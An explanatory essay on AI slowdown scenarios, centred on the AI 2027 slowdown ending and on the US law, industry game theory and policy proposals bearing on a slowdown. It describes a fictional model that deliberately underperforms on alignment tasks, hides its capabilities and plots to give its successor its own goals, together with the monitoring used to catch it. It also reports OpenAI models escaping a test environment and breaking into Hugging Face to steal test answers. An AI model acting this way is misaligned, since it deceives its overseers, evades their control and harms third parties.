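# Slowdown scenarios in AI development: what oversight, centralisation and outside experts would require in practice

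## What happens in an AI slowdown scenario?

An AI slowdown scenario describes how people could deliberately slow the improvement of frontier models, usually so that safety work can catch up. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A pause is stricter than a slowdown, because it completely stops some activity, such as training larger models, for a while.

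The best-known slowdown scenario is one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month forecast written as a story. In that ending, the leading American AI company and the US government jointly take charge of the company's research, retire a model they have come to distrust and build a safer one, while a Chinese rival catches up.

### What drives AI progress

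Developers make models more capable by using more compute and by finding better algorithms. Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run models, and the processing those chips deliver. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent progress to compute and half to algorithms. They estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and they imagine a company whose new data centres could train a model using 10²⁸.

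AI models now write code and run experiments for the people who design their successors. If each generation speeds up development of the next, the result is recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress in one week. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish but excludes growth in compute, so a multiplier of 4 only about doubles the overall pace of AI progress.

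The multiplier measures the speed of research relative to human researchers, and faster research still meets the same obstacles. Suppose the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year under human researchers. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human research would have reached diminishing returns after five to ten years, the faster research would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

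Estimates of the real effect vary widely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess that AI makes coding about twice as fast. It also cites a study by the evaluation group METR that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. For AI research labour as a whole, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7. None of these is quite a progress multiplier, since faster coding does not make an experiment finish sooner. All of them are far below the multipliers of 20 to 70 at which the slowdown in the story takes place.

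Researchers disagree about how much AI labour can speed up progress without faster growth in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that compute and METR's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task AI models can complete, both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From this and a model in which spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, they derive that the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. The model assumes that software alone cannot produce runaway progress. If the model is right, anything that slows the growth of compute slows AI progress about equally. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, automated researchers improve algorithms dozens of times faster while compute grows at its normal rate. Limiting new chips would do little in that scenario, and a slowdown would have to restrain the automated research.

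People want a way to slow down mostly because of that second picture. Alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and follow the rules its developers intend, depends on people being able to check what the system does. In the story, humans already need several days to verify one day's output from a model called Agent-3. Kokotajlo told Axios in July 2026 that delay "gives society more time to prepare" (*First look*). He and his co-authors worry about loss of control, but also about mass unemployment, governments having too little time to make policy, and power becoming concentrated in a few companies and countries. That same month, employees of four leading developers also asked Washington to help them build a slowdown plan, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

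### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. By September 2027, OpenBrain's research depends on a model called Agent-4. About 300,000 copies of it work at roughly 50 times human speed, and they speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 50. DeepCent has benefited from stealing the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). OpenBrain has a two-month lead, meaning DeepCent would need two months to reach OpenBrain's present capability.

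The safety team then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed model had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also detect signs of deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The researchers ask in an internal memo for Agent-4 to be suspended, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

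In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about how much power one company holds, expands an existing defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive offers a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring.

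The story's ending depends on the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, and by 2030 AI systems have killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6 to 4 to slow down and reassess, a result that would take two members switching sides.

The committee keeps Agent-4 running at first, but OpenBrain locks the shared memory its copies had used to coordinate. This forces them to message one another in English, which weaker models can read and check. OpenBrain also hurriedly vets several dozen outside alignment researchers. Only about ten people on the project had worked on alignment for a year or more, so the newcomers quintuple its expertise. The enlarged team isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks and asks each the same questions. Unable to coordinate, they give contradictory answers. The researchers work out that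 Agent-4 has largely learned how to read a neural network's inner workings and has hidden this so that it can give the next model its own goals instead of OpenBrain's. The company shuts Agent-4 down in response.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can follow. It is still misaligned, but its overseers can now see any plotting as it happens. Reasoning in English lowers its performance, and its multiplier on algorithmic progress is 20, against 70 for Agent-4 by that time. Even in this slowdown, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as unaided humans would make in 20 months.

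In November the company and the government try to protect what remains of OpenBrain's lead after the slowdown. The president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 calls this a form of soft nationalisation, or government control without government ownership. It is also an extreme case of centralisation, the gathering of compute, staff and decisions under one authority, and it speeds OpenBrain up.

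This only partly works. By December OpenBrain and DeepCent have models of similar capability, and OpenBrain's remaining advantage is five times as much compute. Hundreds more alignment researchers join over the following weeks, and in January 2028 the project has Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-3 follows in February with a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent's model. In April the project builds Safer-4, which is far beyond the best humans in every field, despite pleas from some of the alignment team for more time.

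The race ending reaches the same level in December 2027, so all the upheaval of the slowdown ending delays superintelligence by about four months, which in the story is just long enough. The two countries' AI systems negotiate a treaty in the summer of 2028, and the rest of the story is peaceful and prosperous, though a very small group of people is in charge.

### How the authors wrote it, and how much weight it can bear

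According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* web edition, the team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, then threw the draft away and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people informed the text. In a tabletop exercise, players take the parts of governments, companies and so on and act out a crisis. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes the group's version as a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, and says the team has now run it more than 30 times, with staff of AI companies, congressional aides and journalists among the players. (The same page credits the scenario to "more than a dozen" exercises, so the exact number is unclear.)

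The game starts in April 2027 of the story because that is the last point considered anywhere near a robust prediction. The slowdown vote comes six months later in the story. Runs from this starting point have varied widely. Most end in superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. In some, governments never recognise what is happening, and a few lead to a world war.

Such games help people notice possibilities they had not considered, but they are poor at producing probabilities because the results depend on who takes part and what the organisers tell them. To try to address the dependence on participants, RAND ran one AI crisis game four times with different people, who advised the president during a huge cyberattack that nobody could attribute. Repeating a game shows where groups given the same facts diverge, but not how often real officials would choose one course over another. The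 Centre for Future Generations, which has written its own AI scenarios, warns that fast and self-reinforcing change in AI makes historical analogies less useful, and does not present its approach as a universally replicable method.

AI Futures Project discloses a further weakness of the slowdown ending as evidence. It wrote the race ending first, without aiming at any particular outcome, and then wrote the slowdown ending to reach a good outcome. It notes that the second was harder to write because the story had to get there from a bad starting position. The good outcome is therefore not evidence that slowdowns of this type succeed, but the ending does show what had to go right in the story.

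The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* makes a similar case for the method, arguing that many proposals sound sensible in the abstract but run into trouble once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they help. The same test can be applied to *AI 2027*. Wei Dai, a well-known writer on AI risk, asked why Agent-4 lets people lock its memory without resisting, when it handles the company's network security and could have seen the decision coming. Kokotajlo's answers, collected in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, are that the model might be brilliant at research but weak at office politics, that an escape attempt would be very risky for it, and that the committee might manage to act out of its sight. He also conceded that the question could be taken as an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown ending. That seems right, since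 the ending needs a model that is clever enough to be dangerous but slow to notice that it is about to lose.

Two other objections bear on how much time there would be. Max Harms, another critic, doubted that a single company would be clearly ahead of its rivals. The authors replied that most industries have a leader, and that when progress is very fast, even a short lead becomes a wide gap in capability. Steve Newman argued that the forecast squeezes about a century of ordinary research into roughly a year, and that one persistent bottleneck anywhere in the process would prevent this. The authors endorse Greenblatt's reply that an AI better than the best humans at every research task leaves no human bottleneck, though the supply of compute for experiments could still be one. If Newman is right, a slowdown would be less frantic than in the story, because a two-month lead would represent much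 less progress.

The dates are less certain than the story's calendar suggests. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. When the AI Futures Project checked its forecasts for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

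Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend the scenario they describe. They think choosing to slow down was better than choosing to race, but say they do not endorse many of the other decisions in either branch. They consider the slowdown ending optimistic about the technical side of alignment, and describe it as their best guess at how humanity might "muddle through" with luck, hard work and the right people winning power struggles.

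### Seven preconditions

Read as a set of requirements, the slowdown ending needs all of the following.

1. There has to be warning evidence, and it has to reach people who can act on it. In the story a few researchers find it and a leak does the rest. The authors themselves think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught a model like Agent-4.
2. Somebody needs the legal power to impose a slowdown. The committee owes its existence to a change in a defence contract. The seizure of compute rests on the DPA and on rival executives who agree not to sue and accept token payments in exchange for a place in the merged project. Without their cooperation, the authors expect "a huge political and legal nightmare".
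3. The committee has to be competent enough to weigh disputed technical evidence while the chief executive is offering an easier way out. In the race ending the same body accepts some quick fixes and takes the disappearance of the warning signs for success.
4. Qualified outside experts must exist, be willing, and be able to start within days or weeks. OpenBrain needs several dozen at once and hundreds by the new year. A few months earlier, when security clearances became compulsory, the project had sidelined or dismissed staff who sympathised with AI safety, for fear that they would leak.
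5. The compute has to be movable. American organisations hold about 70% of the world's AI compute in the story, but the authors assume that OpenBrain can use only 50%. The rest sits in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure.
6. The leader needs enough of a lead to spend. OpenBrain begins with two months and has nothing left by December.
7. Foreign governments have to respond in a way the slowing country can live with. China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown, and in the end does not. Had it attacked Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips come from, the plan would have collapsed.

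Several of these depend on one another, and the sixth affects all the others. A clearance process that takes three months would not help a company with a two-month lead. Hiring experts before the alarm would help, but the need for them is much harder to see then.

Requirements that each look achievable can still be unlikely to all be met. The paper makes a similar point about its own dates. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and a wave of public unrest each have a 30% chance, none is likely, but at least one probably happens. By the same reasoning, seven independent conditions with an 80% chance each would all hold only about one time in five. These figures are illustrative, and the conditions are surely not independent, since a frightening and unambiguous warning would make the law, the experts and perhaps the foreign response easier to obtain. Most of the doubt would then be about the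 first condition, the warning itself, which in the story is neither early nor unambiguous.

### Three kinds of slowdown

A single leading company can use its lead to slow down, as OpenBrain does in October 2027. The attraction is that it doesn't have to persuade its competitors or other countries. But the slowdown can last only as long as the lead, because once a rival catches up, holding back any longer just puts a less cautious developer in front. Taking domestic rivals' compute can extend the time available, but it requires everything in the second and fifth preconditions.

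A government can instead set rules for all the developers in its territory. No company then loses ground to a domestic competitor by being careful, and nobody has to move any chips. The milder form of this, which people began to call "pacing" in 2026, slows frontier development by rule but lets it continue. Under a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, with some of the research effort going into making further automation of AI research safer. The institute also wants near-term policy to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI systems. But domestic rules don't bind foreign developers, so slowing down still uses up a lead, in this case the lead of the country's best developer over the best one abroad.

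The third kind is an international agreement, under which the main AI powers all slow down and check on one another. The slowdown no longer depends on how long the leader can stay ahead, but each side needs a way to confirm that the others are complying. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is optimistic about this, arguing that AI companies already log so much of their work that inspectors could learn a great deal from read-only access to the records. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats discuss such a deal in December 2027, with the technical means already under development. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the checks, so they do nothing. The *AI 2027* team nevertheless now favours an international agreement, in a July 2026 plan that it gives a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez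 and Cox.

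## Who could order a slowdown, and under what law?

No US law now in force clearly lets a president close five companies' AI projects and have their computers sold to a competitor, as the president does in *AI 2027*. The story relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA), but nearly all of the act's strong powers are for getting things made. A president who wanted to stop work, or to move property from one company to another, would have to interpret the act very broadly and then defend that interpretation in court. In the story, there is no court case because the rival executives agree not to sue.

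### What the Defense Production Act permits

Title II of the act let the government requisition property, which would have suited the scenario well. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the powers to control wages and prices, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer credit. Only Titles I, III and VII of the original seven remain.

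Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other work. It also lets the president decide who gets a material in short supply, a power known as allocation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the material must be "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and there must be no way to meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

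Advanced AI chips might well pass that test. A president could probably come closest to the transfer in the story by placing priority orders for computing time with OpenBrain's rivals, then letting OpenBrain use that time as a defence contractor. The rivals would have less compute for their own training, but they would still own the chips, the government would have to pay them, and they could keep developing models with what was left. If the government used the orders to take all their capacity and shut them down, a court might well treat that as a seizure rather than a purchase.

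Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things that national defence needs. The government could use it to help OpenBrain build data centres, but not to close anyone else's. Title VII contains definitions and smaller powers. One lets companies make government-approved voluntary agreements, and another allows a reserve of industry executives whom the president can call into government service. The reserve could help to staff an oversight committee, but the government couldn't use either power to force a company to do anything.

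Recent presidents have used the act often, mostly to increase supply. Trump and Biden both invoked it during the pandemic, for vaccine contracts among other things. Biden later used it for munitions and clean energy, and Trump has used it for minerals and natural gas. *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that one of the latest payments went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The voluntary agreements are also getting new attention. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official wanted to use them to let defence suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude". Without such an agreement, the suppliers would risk breaking antitrust law.

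The government has used the Defense Production Act on AI developers at least once. In January 2024 the Biden administration began requiring them to report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement gave officials information but no power to stop a model, and Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later.

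Most of the act also expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date from 30 September as part of a stopgap funding measure. The measure passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so another renewal is likely, but the act lapsed as recently as October and November 2025.

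During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, federal agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they can probably still place orders under contracts that already have priority. A president who expected to need Title I for AI would therefore benefit from having such contracts in place before a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few sections never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and the review of foreign investment.

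A reform bill, which a House committee approved by 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the act to 2031 and allow the use of Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Because the president declares national emergencies, this restriction would probably add a step to a slowdown order without preventing one.

### The threat against Anthropic

The clearest test of the act's reach over an AI company came in February 2026 and ended before any court could rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a military contract that prohibited their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and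 gave the company until Friday to accept. Officials said that if it refused, they might declare it a supply-chain risk and use the DPA to take the software anyway. This account of the meeting comes from people familiar with it, cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that what the Act allows depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. The same question matters for a slowdown. An order to sell the military an existing service is close to what Congress had in mind in Title I. An order to build a different product is further from it, and an order to stop building one is further still, because the government would acquire nothing.

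On the Friday, the administration apparently dropped the DPA threat and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. The law firm Jones Walker says the legal basis was a procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and calls the result a procurement blacklist. Anthropic promised to challenge the designation, which allowed a six-month transition.

Nobody outside the administration knows why it changed course, so the episode does not show that the DPA cannot reach AI companies. It does show how the act can lose support. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed it to give officials "tools to extort American companies", and she and a colleague warned that using it this way would destroy the bipartisan agreement to keep it strong (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Any president who wanted to use the act for a slowdown would need that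 agreement each time the act was due to expire.

### Seizure and compensation

A president might try to order a slowdown without a statute. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, steelworkers gave notice of a nationwide strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary to take over the mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3, holding that the president could not seize private property on his own authority, even in wartime.

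The DPA's requisition power still existed at the time, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not used it and called its procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. So restoring Title II would not necessarily let a president carry out the transfer within weeks that the scenario requires.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual way to apply the case. Jackson thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. Congress once granted a power to requisition property and then let it expire, which suggests that a seizure of AI compute would fall in the weakest category. The government could reply that a lapse in 1953 is poor evidence of what Congress wants for AI. It could also cite other statutes, such as the Military Selective Service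 Act, which still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But that law is meant to make the plant produce, so it would be a strange basis for closing one.

The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* takes the opposite view. It argues that the president already has an inherent emergency power over AI companies, which Congress could override. Its proposed executive order would expire after a year unless independent directors identified continuing national security concerns. The article distinguishes this order from the outright nationalisation that the court prohibited in 1952, and compares it to taking the Manhattan Project out of private hands. That precedent is hypothetical, because the government ran the project from the start. The argument is more plausible for supervising companies than for closing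 them and selling their chips, which looks a lot like what Truman did.

Even with a statute, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually market value, when it takes private property for public use. For the transfer in the story, the government would owe the price of nearly a third of the world's AI chips. The rival executives settle for token payments, but their shareholders could sue them for giving away the companies' main assets. That matters more now that Anthropic is publicly traded.

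Senator Sanders has proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies, arguing that AI was built from humanity's collective knowledge. Under the same clause, this plan would be unconstitutional even if Congress passed it, according to *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

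Rules that only restrict what a company does with its property are much safer legally. Courts usually weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the rule, and owners often lose. Companies will still challenge such rules. xAI, for example, has argued that a California law requiring it to describe its training data takes its trade secrets without payment, according to Lawfare. Still, a law that prohibited everyone from training models above some size would be far easier to defend than an order to hand over the chips, and much cheaper. This is a reason to prefer a slowdown in which nobody has to move any compute.

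### Contracts, shares, export rules and lawsuits

The Oversight Committee is the better-founded part of the story because it rests on a defence contract. A company can agree by contract to give officials seats on a committee, access to its research or even a veto over new models. This soft nationalisation by consent needs no new law, but it covers only companies that want the government's business enough to accept. Anthropic, for example, kept its two restrictions even though it lost its standing as a supplier.

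The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 Trump announced that it would take a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, making it the company's largest shareholder. *The Shareholder President*, an article in the *University of Illinois Law Review*, calls this unprecedented because there was no emergency, no authorising law and no timetable for selling the stake. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* discusses such stakes alongside the steel case, but Intel agreed to its deal, unlike the steel companies whose mills Truman seized.

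A "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, could let officials stop a training run with a very small investment, whereas a 10% stake on its own would not. The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the company. It could demand this because the law on foreign investment allows the president to block such purchases, and courts rarely interfere. The government would not have this leverage over an American AI developer with no foreign buyer, though a large foreign investment might provide it.

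Export controls affect more of the industry than shares do, but they target what leaves the country. They can stop American companies from sending chips or controlled technology to China, and a company may need a licence even to share such technology with a foreign employee in California. They do not limit the size of the models American companies train at home. Their main use in a slowdown is to protect the country's lead over foreign competitors, which slowing down reduces.

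A court could in principle order a slowdown without the president or Congress. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (*Claims Journal*, November 2026) reports that the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The warnings are good evidence that the danger is serious. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have to show that they themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. Even if they succeeded, the judge would have to define which research should stop and then supervise the halt. A consumer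 protection law seems a weak basis for such an order, and appeals could take years.

### What federal law requires now

Federal law does not require a developer to get permission before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. The executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a model 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides, in consultation with other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that the order creates no licensing or permit requirement, and that Congress would probably have to pass a law to make clearance mandatory, except for companies that sell to the government.

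In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, had already announced voluntary early-access agreements with several developers. Under the new process, officials can raise concerns in private or use the 30 days to prepare for a model's effects, but the order gives them no way to stop a developer from releasing the model.

Attempts to go further have not succeeded so far. In June, two House members, one from each party, published a discussion draft that would require outside audits, transparency reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. For three years, it would also override state laws on AI model development. In September, opponents blocked a bill to make federal review of frontier models mandatory. On 29 September, the White House issued another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president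 praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI. These mainly require transparency, so a state official may learn that a model is dangerous without being able to stop anyone from using it.

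### Amodei's five principles

The most detailed recent proposal to fill this gap is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Amodei, who heads a company that the proposal would regulate. He proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would need testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block deployment of any model that failed.

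That would not have helped with Agent-4, which was already dangerous while OpenBrain was using it internally. Amodei's proposal of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), closes this gap. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles as follows:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
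2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block training and internal use as well as release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside the company, roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning the kind with no humans involved. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
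5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle would most change who can order a slowdown. It would give officials the power that OpenBrain's committee has in the story, but over every developer in the country. The fifth could go further, because it would slow companies down even if none of their models had failed a test. Amodei still opposes a pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable", and wants strong export controls so that the slowdown does not let China take the lead.

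Amodei wants a law because he thinks voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects. When he published his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first accusation has some force, since a large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a small one. But a compute threshold would exempt most small developers, and a rule that stops the leading companies from training seems unlikely to protect their position.

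I find the worry about abuse more serious. An official who can block a training run can also threaten to block it for other reasons, and the officials who threatened Anthropic in February were angry about the terms of a contract. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and the June version called for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework published with the June essay, also warns against overly broad regulatory power.

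Such protections would delay an emergency slowdown. If a company can demand a hearing and an appeal before an order takes effect, a model like Agent-4 could keep working for months. Some regulators avoid this delay by acting first and allowing a challenge afterwards. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019. A similar power over AI would be fast enough, but a vindictive official could use it to harm a company. In a close race, a few weeks of delay can do lasting damage even if the company later wins its challenge.

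A more basic problem is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, as Amodei concedes in the June essay. Any power to stop training would face this problem, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Officials would have to judge from the company's plans and its earlier models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states go further and should leave companies liable for the harm they cause. Such a law would leave more than one way to restrain a developer, and a company with federal approval might still face a stricter rule in California.

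The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a bill of this kind could become law before 2029 only if many Republicans voted for it or Trump changed his mind.

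### The EU and China

In the EU, the European Commission mainly holds this power. Under the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. But the act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have trouble stopping a model that a company was still developing and used only for its own research.

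China's Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, reviews many generative AI services before they open to the public and can order a provider to suspend one. The 2023 rules behind these powers exempt research not offered to the public, but the Chinese state has less need of a specific statute to act. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, and the company did not fight them in court.

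## Could competing developers slow down without being ordered to?

Developers can slow down voluntarily, and two did so briefly in 2026. OpenAI paused training after its models broke into another company's systems in July, and in November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither waited for its competitors to do the same. A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement between developers, because a company that holds back alone falls behind those that don't. US antitrust law makes such an agreement risky.

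### A race between two companies

Suppose two equally capable companies compete for a market worth 100, and each must choose whether to slow down or race. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it takes 80. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that destroys the market for both. These numbers are invented, but in any such case the choice depends on how much market share a company gains by racing and how much racing raises the risk of disaster.

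| Choices | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff if a disaster only destroys the market | Expected payoff if a disaster also costs each company 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 10% | 45 each | 35 each |
| One races | 30% | 56 for the racer, 14 for the other | 26 for the racer, −16 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 30 each | −10 each |

If a disaster would destroy only the market, a company does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 56 instead of 45 if the other slows down, and 30 instead of 14 if the other races. So both race and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI industry as being in one.

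If each company thinks it would lose much more than its share of the market in a disaster, racing while its rival slows is worth less to it than both slowing (26 against 35). A company that expects its rival to slow down will then do the same, but it will still race if it expects the rival to race. With these figures, slowing has the higher expected payoff for a company that sees more than a 40% chance of its rival slowing too. The extra loss from a disaster has to exceed 55 before a company would match a rival's slowdown, and above 160 it would slow down even if its rival raced.

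Letting the companies see each other's choices helps only if they fear disaster enough. If they do, one company can slow down first and the other will follow, because its payoff is 35 if it slows down too and 26 if it races. If they don't, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a company that saw its rival slow down would race for a payoff of 56.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies may slow down if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose again with every new model, and each will slow down until the other races, then race from then on. A company that cheats gains 11 once and loses 15 in every later round. This is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is always at least 42%. If a company needs three rounds to notice that the other is cheating, the chance has to be at least 75%. A voluntary slowdown therefore depends on quick detection and a good chance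 that the race will continue. In *AI 2027*, where a few months decide everything, the companies would have few later rounds to worry about.

### Offers and appeals

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

In an essay on recursive self-improvement published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They wanted several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with prior agreement on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge. The offer implied that Anthropic feared disaster enough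 to prefer slowing down together. But it did not require Anthropic to slow down as long as nobody could check whether the others had stopped.

OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

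On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the incident might meet that threshold, but that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Altman later said that the incident had forced the company to pause training.

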